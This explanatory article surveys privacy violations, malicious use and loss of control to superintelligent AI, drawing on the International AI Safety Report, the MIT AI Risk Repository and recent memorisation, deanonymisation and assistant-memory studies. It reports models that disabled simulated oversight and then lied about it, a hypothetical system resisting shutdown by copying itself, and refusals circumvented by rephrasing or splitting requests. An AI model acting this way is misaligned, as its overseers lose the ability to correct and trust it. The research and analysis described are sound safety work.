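# Privacy violations, malicious use and superintelligence as separate AI safety concerns

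## What the three concerns are and how they are classified

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. AI systems can expose personal information, people can use AI to hurt others, and future systems might become too capable for humans to control. Company policies, laws and research programmes often group these concerns as "AI risk", although they have different causes and partly different remedies.

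Most of the discussion concerns general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task and is used in chatbots and coding assistants. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, so the models that qualify change every few months. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, so it can send an email or spend money itself, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text.

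### Definitions

A *privacy violation* is obtaining, inferring, revealing or using information about a person in a way that breaks the norms under which people shared it. Suppose a chatbot's training data included a web page with a woman's private telephone number, and the chatbot prints the number when a stranger asks about her. This violates her privacy even though nobody planned it and the stranger may not have wanted the number.

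Official texts tend to define privacy by control rather than by norms. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes it as the right of a person or group to control how others access or process their sensitive information and activities. The report, chaired by the Montréal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the first full edition of a series that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ over material that is already public. Someone who posts on an open forum has given up control in practice, yet the other members may never have expected a company to train a model on their conversations.

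*Malicious use*, which many authors call misuse, is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. Voice cloning is a common example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how scammers have imitated executives and family members to make victims transfer money.

*Superintelligence* means a still hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all intellectual work. For example, a company might let such a system run its research and data centres. The system's aims could differ from what the company intended, and by the time engineers tried to switch it off, it could have copied itself to computers they cannot reach.

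That story contains two further ideas. *Misalignment* means that a system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended, and it already occurs in small and harmless forms. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned but posed no such danger, because anyone could stop it.

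Superintelligence is therefore not a harm in itself. People who list it next to privacy violations and malicious use generally mean loss of control to a misaligned superintelligent system. The glossaries of both editions define artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks, but not superintelligence. The relevant chapters in both are called "loss of control".

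### Interest, intent and capability

The three concerns are named for different things. "Privacy violation" refers to the interest that is harmed, which is a person's claim over information about herself. "Malicious use" refers to the intent behind a harm, whatever the harm is. "Superintelligence" refers to a level of capability and doesn't specify who is harmed or whether anyone intended it.

Privacy violations, malicious use and superintelligence are distinct AI safety concerns, but they can overlap and do not cover the whole field. The first depends on whether an event harmed someone's interest in personal information, the second on whether a person intended harm, and the third on whether the system far exceeded human ability. These are separate yes-or-no questions, so there are eight possible combinations. Some real incidents fall under more than one concern, and others fall under none.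 For example, a medical chatbot that gives the wrong dose by mistake violates nobody's privacy, serves no malicious plan and does not need great intelligence.

Some events are both privacy violations and malicious use, so adding the counts for each would count those events twice. Solving one problem completely can also leave another unsolved. If researchers learned to build a superintelligent system that always did exactly what its owner asked, that would solve misalignment, at least between the system and its owner. But malicious use would become much more dangerous, because the outcome would depend on who the owner was.

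### The MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough attempt to classify AI risks, shows how hard it is to sort them by a single criterion. It gathered 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications, which the team found by searching academic databases, following citations in both directions and asking the people who wrote the documents they had found to suggest more. The repository's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, now lists over 1,700 risks from 74 classifications.

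Slattery and colleagues had hoped to merge the older classifications into a single scheme but could not. Some sorted risks by cause ("Humans create dangerous AI by mistake") and others by hazard ("Misuse"), and the two kinds of category don't translate into each other. They therefore made two taxonomies, which people can use separately or together.

The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by three variables. *Entity* is whether a human or an AI system makes the decision or takes the action that causes the risk. *Intent* is whether the outcome was expected in the pursuit of a goal. *Timing* is whether the risk arises before or after the system is deployed. Each variable also has an "other" category for risks that fit neither value or that the source did not describe clearly. AI systems cause 41% of the risks in the collection and humans cause 39%. Intentional risks make up 34% and unintentional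 ones 35%. More risks arise after deployment (62%) than before it (13%).

Malicious use is the easiest of the three concerns to classify. Its cause is human and intentional, and it mostly occurs after deployment, although someone who plants hidden code in a model during training acts earlier. Privacy violation has no single classification because the term doesn't specify a cause. When a developer collects medical records without permission, the cause is human and occurs before deployment. When a chatbot prints a person's telephone number, the cause is the AI, and the violation is unintentional and occurs after deployment. When a stalker uses an AI system to find a former partner's address, the cause is human and intentional.

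Intent is hard to classify for superintelligence. If a system resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, the harm counts as intentional under the taxonomy, with the AI system as the entity, because it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even though no human wanted it. Another author might describe the same disaster as a mistake by the developers, which would make it human and unintentional. Slattery and colleagues coded every risk as its source presented it, without adding their own interpretation, so the codes reflect how people write about AI risks as much as how the risks arise.

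The second taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains, with 24 subdomains below them:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

Privacy violation has its own subdomain in the second domain, for compromise of privacy by "obtaining, leaking, or correctly inferring sensitive information". Malicious use is the whole of the fourth domain, which covers disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud. Malicious surveillance is therefore classified there and not under privacy. Superintelligence has no entry. The closest are two subdomains of the seventh domain, one for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human goals and one for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. In the description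 of the dangerous capabilities subdomain, mass harm can come from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure, which supports the point that a capability can be dangerous whatever the intent behind it.

The repository also shows roughly how much attention each risk receives. Of its documents, 71% discuss malicious use in some form and 59% discuss the compromise of privacy, compared with 48% for AI systems with goals of their own and 25% for dangerous capabilities. These figures measure how often documents discuss a risk, not how likely or serious it is. Expert ratings are a better, though still shaky, guide to likelihood and severity. A reader who relies on any one classification will probably miss some risks, because the average document mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains and none mentioned more than 19.

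Neither taxonomy has a variable for who suffers or for whether the damage can be undone, and on these the three concerns differ most.

| Concern | Cause | Victim | Scale | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | Careless handling of data, a leak from a model, or a deliberate search | The person whom the information concerns, often without knowing it | From one person to everyone in a dataset | Low: deletion can limit further spread, but people who have learned a fact still know it |
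| Malicious use | A decision by a person or group to do harm | The chosen target, and sometimes bystanders | From one defrauded customer to mass casualties | Mixed: a bank may return money, but nothing undoes a death |
| Superintelligence (loss of control) | A misaligned system, or people who remove the limits on one | Potentially everyone, its developers included | From a society to the whole of humanity | Very low: regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible |

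In the first row, reversibility depends on the type of data, since people can change a leaked password but not a leaked diagnosis. The harm may also come late. Bengio points out that a long time can pass between collecting sensitive data and deploying a system trained on it, so a violation can stay hidden for years. In the last row, Bengio and colleagues include irreversibility in the definition. They distinguish these scenarios from present-day cases in which a system misbehaves and its operators correct it.

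### The International AI Safety Report

Governments are more likely to meet the three concerns in the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts. Both editions use the same three categories. *Malicious use* covers deliberate harm. *Malfunctions* are cases in which a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. *Systemic risks* result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for dangers that come from the most capable models.)

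These categories describe mechanisms, so they are closer to the causal taxonomy than to the seven domains. Malicious use maps directly onto one of them. Loss of control counts as a malfunction, even for a superintelligent system, because the glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, however competent the system may be. The same scenario can therefore be a malfunction here and an intentional act by an AI system in the MIT repository. The two classifications are compatible because the first refers to people's intentions and the second to the system's goal.

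Bengio and colleagues limit the loss-of-control chapter to *active* loss of control, in which a system undermines human oversight. They place *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer exercise control, partly with the risks to human autonomy, under systemic risks.

The classification of privacy has been less settled. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the series, had a section on models that leak their training data and people who use models to invade others' privacy. Bengio kept a privacy section in 2025, classified it under systemic risks, and divided it into risks from training on personal data, risks from handling sensitive information during use, and intentional harm by malicious actors. This classification is hard to defend by the report's own categories.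 A model that prints one person's health record has malfunctioned, and a criminal who uses AI to identify an anonymous writer is using it maliciously. Neither harm requires AI to be widely deployed across society. Privacy was probably placed under systemic risks because the report's categories describe how harm happens, and privacy, an interest that can be harmed, doesn't fit naturally into any of them.

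The 2026 edition has no section on privacy. Bengio and colleagues explain in a footnote that it is narrower than the previous edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Of the 2025 edition's six systemic risks, it keeps only the labour market, and it adds human autonomy. They chose to focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and a scientific review can help most. They also want to complement the work of other bodies that look at the broader effects of AI, in particular the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments had made a similar split in their declaration at the Bletchley Park summit, which named misuse, control and cybersecurity as frontier risks and listed privacy among the wider impacts, along with human rights and fairness.

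The change is one of scope, not a finding that the problem has shrunk. The reason for it is only partly convincing. Bengio had counted privacy violations among the harms that were already well established, so the word "emerging" fits them poorly. But the same edition described the scale of those violations as hard to know and treated the amount of training data that models memorise as an open question, so privacy would seem to qualify if the test is uncertainty.

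The 2026 edition dropped privacy as a separate topic but covers part of it under malicious use. Fake sexual images of real people, which the 2025 edition mentioned under both headings, still have several pages because someone makes them on purpose. Accidental leaks fit only under privacy, so the 2026 edition leaves them out.

### Safety and security

In many branches of engineering, *safety* means protection against accidents and *security* means protection against attackers. Some people who work on AI would like to keep that usage, which would make malicious use a security matter and limit AI safety to unintended harm.

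A good argument for this is that accidents have rates, which engineers can measure and reduce, while an attacker looks for whatever weakness is left. Suppose that each harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a model's refusals. That is a decent record for users who make such a request by accident, but someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal, so a team that considers only failure rates will underestimate them. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

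Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* nevertheless use "safety" in the broad sense. The 2026 glossary defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and a secure system as one that withstands technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of its source code. The distinction depends on whether the system causes the harm or is the target of interference, not on whether anyone intends harm. Fraud using a cloned voice is therefore a safety problem, while the theft of a model from its developer's servers is a security problem.

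The MIT repository is less consistent. The word "safety" appears only in the title of its seventh domain, alongside failures and limitations, while malicious actors are in a separate domain. This is close to the narrow sense of safety, but the seventh domain's subdomain on dangerous capabilities includes harm by malicious people. The British government body in the report's secretariat also changed its name, from the AI Safety Institute in the 2025 edition to the AI Security Institute in the 2026 edition. Both editions have a chapter on loss of control.

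How narrowly "AI safety" is defined affects the three concerns unequally. The narrow definition excludes malicious use entirely but still covers some privacy violations. If a model accidentally leaks a woman's telephone number, that is a safety problem, but if a stalker gets the same number out of the same model, that is a security problem. The woman will not care about the difference, and keeping her number out of the training data would have prevented both.

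Loss of control fits the narrow usage worst. Usually no person intends the harm, but a capable misaligned system would behave much more like an attacker than like a faulty component. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues cite, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a person might deliberately direct a system to undermine human control, which the narrow usage would again classify as a security problem. Guarding against loss of control therefore requires methods from both safety and security, including the assumption that the system will find even rare weaknesses in its safeguards, as a patient attacker would.

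## How AI systems expose private information

The theory of *contextual integrity* holds that privacy depends on norms, and not only on secrecy or control. The information scientist Helen Nissenbaum proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people have hidden nothing. The theory suits AI systems well because they often expose people by using information that was already available to someone.

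### Contextual integrity

Privacy, in this theory, is the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which people share the information, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each norm by five parameters:

- the *subject*, whom the information is about
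- the *sender*
- the *recipient*
- the *type* of information
- the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty

Suppose a patient tells her doctor about her depression. She is both the subject and the sender of the information, the doctor is the recipient, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. The flow is still appropriate if the doctor consults a specialist, but selling the same facts to the patient's employer violates her privacy because it changes the recipient and the transmission principle.

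Nissenbaum sees no loss of privacy when tenants show landlords their finances or taxpayers report their earnings, so her account differs from treating privacy as secrecy, under which every disclosure is a loss. It also differs from treating privacy as consent. In her view, the privacy policies that people accept online do not give them real control, so clicking "agree" cannot make every later use of their information appropriate.

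The theory also explains why a correct inference from public or lawfully held data can be a violation. In Nissenbaum's best-known example, the American retailer Target analysed purchase records to identify pregnant customers. The customers knew that Target recorded their purchases, but pregnancy is a different type of information, and the norms for it allow a woman to tell her doctor or family without a retailer finding out. Nissenbaum argues that the norm applies to the inferred fact, however a company obtained it, while companies usually claim that they may infer what they like from data they already hold. If a social network may learn a man's sexual orientation only when he chooses to state it, inferring it from his list of friends breaks that norm, just as buying it from a data broker would.

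Public information can also reveal private facts when one party collects all of it. If ten shoppers each glance into someone's trolley on a different day, each learns very little, but a company that records all ten trolleys may learn that the person is ill. Similarly, an AI system that reads ten years of a person's public posts may learn things that no single post reveals.

Nissenbaum accepts that existing norms can simply reflect the interests of whoever was powerful enough to set them, which is one objection to relying on them. She starts with a presumption against any new practice that breaks a norm, and then weighs the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Health officials tracing an infection may therefore receive a diagnosis against the patient's wishes, because stopping disease is one of the purposes of health care.

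Norms for chatbots are still forming, which is a harder problem. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a study in which Tran and colleagues asked 300 ChatGPT users to judge imagined information flows. Safeguards such as anonymisation affected their judgments more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. If people rely that heavily on anonymisation, it matters a great deal whether it works.

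### Memorisation of training data

Developers train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual continuation of a passage more probable. This mostly teaches the model general patterns of language, but if a passage occurs many times, the model can learn its exact wording, and a user who enters the beginning may get the rest. A model that can reproduce a training passage in this way has *memorised* it. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that the language model GPT-2 had memorised passages containing personal information.

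Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing their training data, so it was unclear how much of that data people could still extract. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave the models only a short opening passage from each book. To rule out coincidence, they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

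Ahmed and colleagues recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in their best run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered 76.8% of the same book from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get around initial refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1, but the other two models complied directly. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures do not rank the models by risk.

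Companies have since replaced these models, but the study is good evidence that a model can store long passages and that refusals don't reliably stop it from reproducing them. It provides little evidence about facts that appeared on only one web page, such as a private person's telephone number, because copies of the famous novel are all over the web and the researchers mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised.

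In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested how often language models reproduce personal information from their training data. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public, and checked by hand 483 email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) from that data. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%. Email addresses were the most exposed, at nearly 20% for the largest model. The result for telephone numbers is much less certain because it is based on only 6 reproduced numbers out of 142.

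But a model can give a correct answer without having memorised it. If the preceding text contains the name Maria Jensen and her firm's web address, a model can guess her email address from the usual pattern. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, controlled for such clues in 32 languages. For each item, they measured the overlap between the prompt and the correct answer, which is roughly the length of the longest string they share divided by the length of the answer. The overlap ranges from 0, when the prompt contains none of the answer, to 1, when it contains all of it.

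Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, recovered 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of telephone numbers. Overlap averaged 0.90 for the recovered email addresses and 0.50 for the others. When Luo and colleagues kept only the prompts with little overlap, recovery fell almost to zero in every language. For many of the recovered telephone numbers, the prompt contained a nearly identical number, such as the same office's fax line. Asking the models for lists of addresses or numbers, without naming anyone, also produced very few real ones.

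The two teams used different models and data, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But Luo and colleagues give good reason to think the 20% figure for email addresses overstates memorisation. It probably overstates the harm too, because anyone who knows someone's name and employer could guess the same address without AI. Real memorisation of rare details seems to be uncommon in these models, but even a low rate can affect many people. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, contains about 12.6 million occurrences of email addresses, so a model that memorised one in a thousand would have memorised about 12,600 of them.

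Neither result transfers easily to frontier models, which are much larger but may be trained on better-filtered data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested facts about 200 individuals in 15 models and found that memorisation rose with model size and with the person's presence on the web. Public figures are therefore more exposed than people who rarely appear online.

The exception may be *fine-tuning*, in which a company trains a finished model further on its own documents. These can include customer files that were never public. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models predicted names from such documents with more confidence than the original models did. It also reports that the share of personal details researchers could extract varied widely across seven languages.

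### Inference from ordinary text

A model can also reveal a fact that was never in its training data. For example, a woman might write on a forum, under a pseudonym, that the Metro from Whitley Bay was late again and that her daughter starts her GCSE courses in September. Although she doesn't state her home or her age, a reader who knows England can tell that she probably lives near Newcastle, since Whitley Bay is on that city's Metro, and that her daughter is about 14, so she is most likely between 35 and 55. A language model has learned the same associations from its training text and can apply them to a million posts.

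*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of this ability. It found that models could infer personal attributes from text on a previously impossible scale. The usual defences did not prevent this. Software that removes names and places leaves many indirect clues, and models trained to refuse harmful requests still made the inferences.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) describes a more recent experiment in which six models had to infer the attributes of invented users from images as well as posts. One model examined the text, another the images, and a third combined their findings. Two other models judged the answers. The systems were faster and more accurate than human participants on the same task.

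This supports the claim that models are good at such inferences, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of how often they would succeed with real people. A computer-generated profile may contain clearer clues than a real person's posts, and the judges were also language models. *Beyond PII* (2025), which examines how users try to guard against inference, notes a lack of real-world datasets and also uses synthetic ones. It adds that people often fail to clean up their messages by hand because the work is tedious.

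Models also infer things that aren't true. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examines the tendency of 12 models from seven families to make up attributes of their users. The MIT repository's definition of a privacy compromise covers only correct inference, but a wrong guess can do just as much damage. For example, an employer might pass a woman over for promotion because its software wrongly labeled her as pregnant.

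### Matching pseudonymous accounts to real people

Attributes become more dangerous when combined, and researchers have known for decades that a few can be enough to single out one person. Latanya Sweeney showed that postal code, date of birth and gender were enough to identify 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb, using only a handful of films. But these methods needed structured data. Matching a forum user's posts to a name took a skilled investigator many hours, so it was rarely worth the effort.

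Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well online anonymity protects people from being identified by large language models (LLMs). They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The team removed names, usernames and links, then gave a description of each person to an agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong one in 25. In most of the other 87 cases, it gave no answer.

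*Recall*, the share of people whom the system finds, was 67%. *Precision*, the share of its answers that are correct, was 90%. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on people who had not identified themselves. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The team selected 33 who had talked about their past research, and the agent offered a name for 11 of them. The team judged nine of these names correct, but could only check them by hand and cannot be certain.

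For larger tests, a fixed sequence of steps replaced the searching agent. A model summarises each person's posts, the system selects the most similar candidates from a database, and a stronger model compares them and reports how confident it is. The system answers only when this confidence is high enough, so an attacker can trade recall for precision. With 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the system found the right account for 45.1% of the people at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for a method adapted from the Netflix work.

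Being one of many candidate accounts protects a person less than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that recall would still be about 27% with 100 million, although nobody has tested that.

People who write less online are harder to identify. In another test, the team took 9,781 people who discussed films on Reddit and treated each person's posts in different communities as two separate accounts. The system was given only film reviews, and at 99% precision it matched only 2.8% of the pairs. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of people whose two sets of posts had one film in common, but 48.1% of those with ten or more.

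The high figures from Hacker News probably don't apply to people who try to stay hidden. Someone who links a forum account to a CV has little reason to be careful about what she writes there. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the recall they measured may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should also apply to real attacks.

Even if it does, precision can fall far, because it also depends on how many of the people searched for have an account to find. In the LinkedIn test everyone had one. A recall of 45.1% at 99% precision means that the system gave a wrong answer in roughly 0.46% of searches. Suppose someone uses it on 10,000 employees, of whom only 100 have an account on the forum. At the same rates, it would find 45 of them and wrongly match about 46 other employees to accounts. A careful attacker can check each answer, so these errors are a nuisance to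 her, but an employer who doesn't check would blame dozens of people for posts they never wrote.

Lermen and colleagues stress that the models use the same clues as a human investigator and mainly reduce the cost. The lower cost is enough to change who is at risk, because at $4 a search, a stalker or an authoritarian government can afford to investigate an anonymous critic who might not have been worth a week's work.

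### Disclosure by assistants and agents

An assistant can leak information that a user gave it willingly. *PersistBench* (2026) explains that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all remember things from one conversation to the next. Typically, the software keeps a list of facts about the user and inserts it into the model's instructions at the start of a new conversation. The model then has to select the facts that are relevant to the task. If it selects wrongly when writing to somebody else, it can reveal a private fact to that person. An agent increases this risk because it may send the message before the user has read it.

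In 2025 Mireshghallah and colleagues created a test called CIMemories to measure such mistakes. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the test uses invented users with 100 or more attributes each, covering health, money, legal matters and relationships, and gives models tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Labels based on the theory of contextual integrity specify whether each attribute is appropriate to share in each task. For example, a bank needs to know an applicant's income but not her medical history. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 69% for frontier models.

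That figure is a maximum, and it comes from invented users with unusually full memories. But the weakness does not seem specific to one test. The same work reports a median failure rate of 53% on PersistBench for "cross-domain leakage", in which a fact from one part of a user's life turns up in an answer about another. Because the answer goes back to the user, most of these failures would be irritating rather than harmful, unless someone else is looking at her screen. *Privacy Collapse* reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can reduce a model's ability to distinguish which memories are appropriate to use.

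A message can reveal a sensitive fact without stating it, so blocking messages that state such facts is not enough to protect privacy. Suppose a pregnant woman asks her assistant to book a table for a work dinner. She doesn't mention the pregnancy, but it is in the assistant's memory. Trying to help, the assistant asks the restaurant for a menu without raw fish, soft cheese or alcohol and copies in her manager, who can guess from the request that she is pregnant.

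*InferPriv* (2026) measures this kind of leak by having a second model act as a recipient, read only the assistant's reply, and try to guess the user's sensitive attribute. Across models and prompts, these guesses revealed substantially more than direct statements did, so tests that search only for direct statements underestimate the problem.

Text written by a model can contain traces of private information too faint for a human reader to notice. For *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave a model 15 randomly selected memories from a user's profile and asked it to write routine text. An adversary then tried to tell from the text whether a particular memory had been among the 15. In some cases it did better than chance, even though the text never discussed the memory. Detecting that a memory was present reveals much less than reading the user's profile would,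 and few real recipients would go to such trouble. But the result suggests that telling a model not to disclose a fact is a weaker protection than leaving the fact out of its instructions for that task.

Keeping personal facts from an assistant can cause harm. If it doesn't know about a guest's nut allergy, it can't warn the restaurant. Someone therefore has to decide which facts each recipient should get, and a user booking a table will not want to review a hundred facts to do so.

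### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a defence against memorisation that has a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record in a dataset can change the result of a computation. In model training, this means the probability of producing any given model must be almost the same with or without that record.

Formally, let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

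Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a larger ε allows the record to make a bigger difference. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for very unlikely results that would reveal more. If both are 0, the record makes no difference.

An example shows what ε means for one person. Suppose an observer wants to know whether developers used a woman's medical record to train a model, and before examining the model thinks that there is a 50% chance. Her prior odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, her odds after examining the model equal her prior odds multiplied by a ratio: the probability of getting this model with the record, divided by the probability of getting it without. If δ is 0, differential privacy keeps that ratio at or below e^ε. Her odds are then at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of

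e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

For ε = 1 this is 73%, and for ε = 2 it is 88%. These are upper limits, and in practice she will usually learn less. The limits also depend on her initial suspicion. If it had been 1%, it could rise to at most about 7% with ε = 2.

In ordinary training, the software calculates how each example should change the model's parameters and adds up the changes. The private version limits the size of each example's contribution and adds random noise to the sum. The model still learns patterns that occur in thousands of documents, but details from a single document are mostly lost.

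In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this method at Google to train a 1-billion-parameter language model from scratch. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (about one in nine billion). They tested roughly a million samples of the training data by giving the model 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some.

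The privacy guarantee reduced the model's quality. The table compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size without the guarantee, and with GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019. The first four rows are scores from Sinha and colleagues. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and give the average share of factual claims in a model's answers that were correct.

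| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Reasoning about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | no score |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

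Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as roughly as good as ordinary models from five years earlier. It loses the most in general knowledge and very little in social reasoning, probably because many trivia facts occur in only a few documents, so the noise hides them along with the private details. The privacy protection may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the data and older methods of the previous generation, Gemma 2.

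The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person, and it treats repeated copies of a document as separate. If a woman's address occurs in two sequences, the limit for both together is ε = 4, which would allow the observer in the example to raise their estimate from 50% to 98%. Some documents could occur up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data. To protect each person, developers would need to know which documents concern whom, and on the open web they generally don't.

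Differential privacy also doesn't address the other ways AI exposes people. It limits what a model learns from any one training record, but inference relies on general knowledge. A perfectly private model can still learn that Whitley Bay is near Newcastle and apply this to a post that a user pastes in. Account matching also uses posts that the system reads after training. An assistant's memory is text supplied to the model for use in its responses, separate from the training data, and adding noise to it would make the assistant useless. Differential privacy is therefore a strong protection against the exposure of training records, but probably not against the mechanism that threatens most people.

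### From leaks to harm

Researchers have measured the technical side of these leaks fairly well. They can count the telephone numbers a model reproduces or the accounts a system matches, and other teams can repeat the test and dispute the result, as happened with memorised email addresses. None of the studies measures how many people AI has harmed by exposing their private information, or how badly.

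One reason is ethical. Lermen and colleagues chose not to run their system on truly pseudonymous accounts from Hacker News or Reddit, because success would have exposed the owners. Subramani and colleagues kept their sample small partly to limit how many people saw private details while checking it. Research on inference and on assistants mostly uses invented users. These are good decisions, but they leave the people who most need protection out of the data.

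A leakage rate also doesn't measure whether anyone uses the leaked information. At $1 to $4 a search, investigating 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. A company or government agency could afford that, but how many have done it is unknown. Many victims could not report the harm because they would not know the cause. For example, a man whose landlord turns him down may never learn that his assistant's email hinted at an illness. Harms that victims can see, such as fake sexual images, are easier to count, so the visible cases are a poor guide to the total.

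Severity is even harder to measure, because the same leak can be trivial or deadly. Most people's addresses are known to hundreds of neighbours, colleagues and delivery drivers. But if a woman is hiding from a violent former husband, revealing her address may put her life in danger. A test that counts each address as one leak misses this difference. Surveys of victims would give a better idea of the harm, especially if they asked how the person who harmed them had found the information, though many victims wouldn't know.

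## How people use AI to cause deliberate harm

Malicious use starts with a person who wants to hurt somebody, and an AI model is only one factor in whether that person succeeds. A scammer with perfectly written messages still has to find people who believe them and collect the money before a bank stops the payment. Most disagreement about malicious use is therefore about how much difference the model makes.

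### From intent to damage

Suppose a man wants to steal money from elderly people by pretending to be their grandchildren. He needs a model that can imitate a voice. If one company turns him away, he can try another, steal somebody's account or download an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computer.

The model then has to give him a better chance of success than he would have had without it. This difference is called the *uplift*, and for a gifted mimic it may be close to zero. The man also has to carry out the plan, which takes recordings of the grandchildren, telephone numbers, a believable story and a bank account that nobody can trace to him. Even then, he may be stopped if the grandmother rings her real grandson or her bank holds the transfer.

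He can fail at any of these steps, so AI makes the most difference when it removes the step where most people fail. If banks blocked nearly every suspicious transfer, a better imitation of a voice would hardly matter.

Uplift depends on what the person could have used instead, such as a search engine, a textbook or a hired accomplice. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word more broadly to mean how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of their operations. In this broader sense, a scammer whose success rate stays the same but who uses AI to contact ten times as many people has also gained uplift.

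A simple formula separates greater success from greater scale:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

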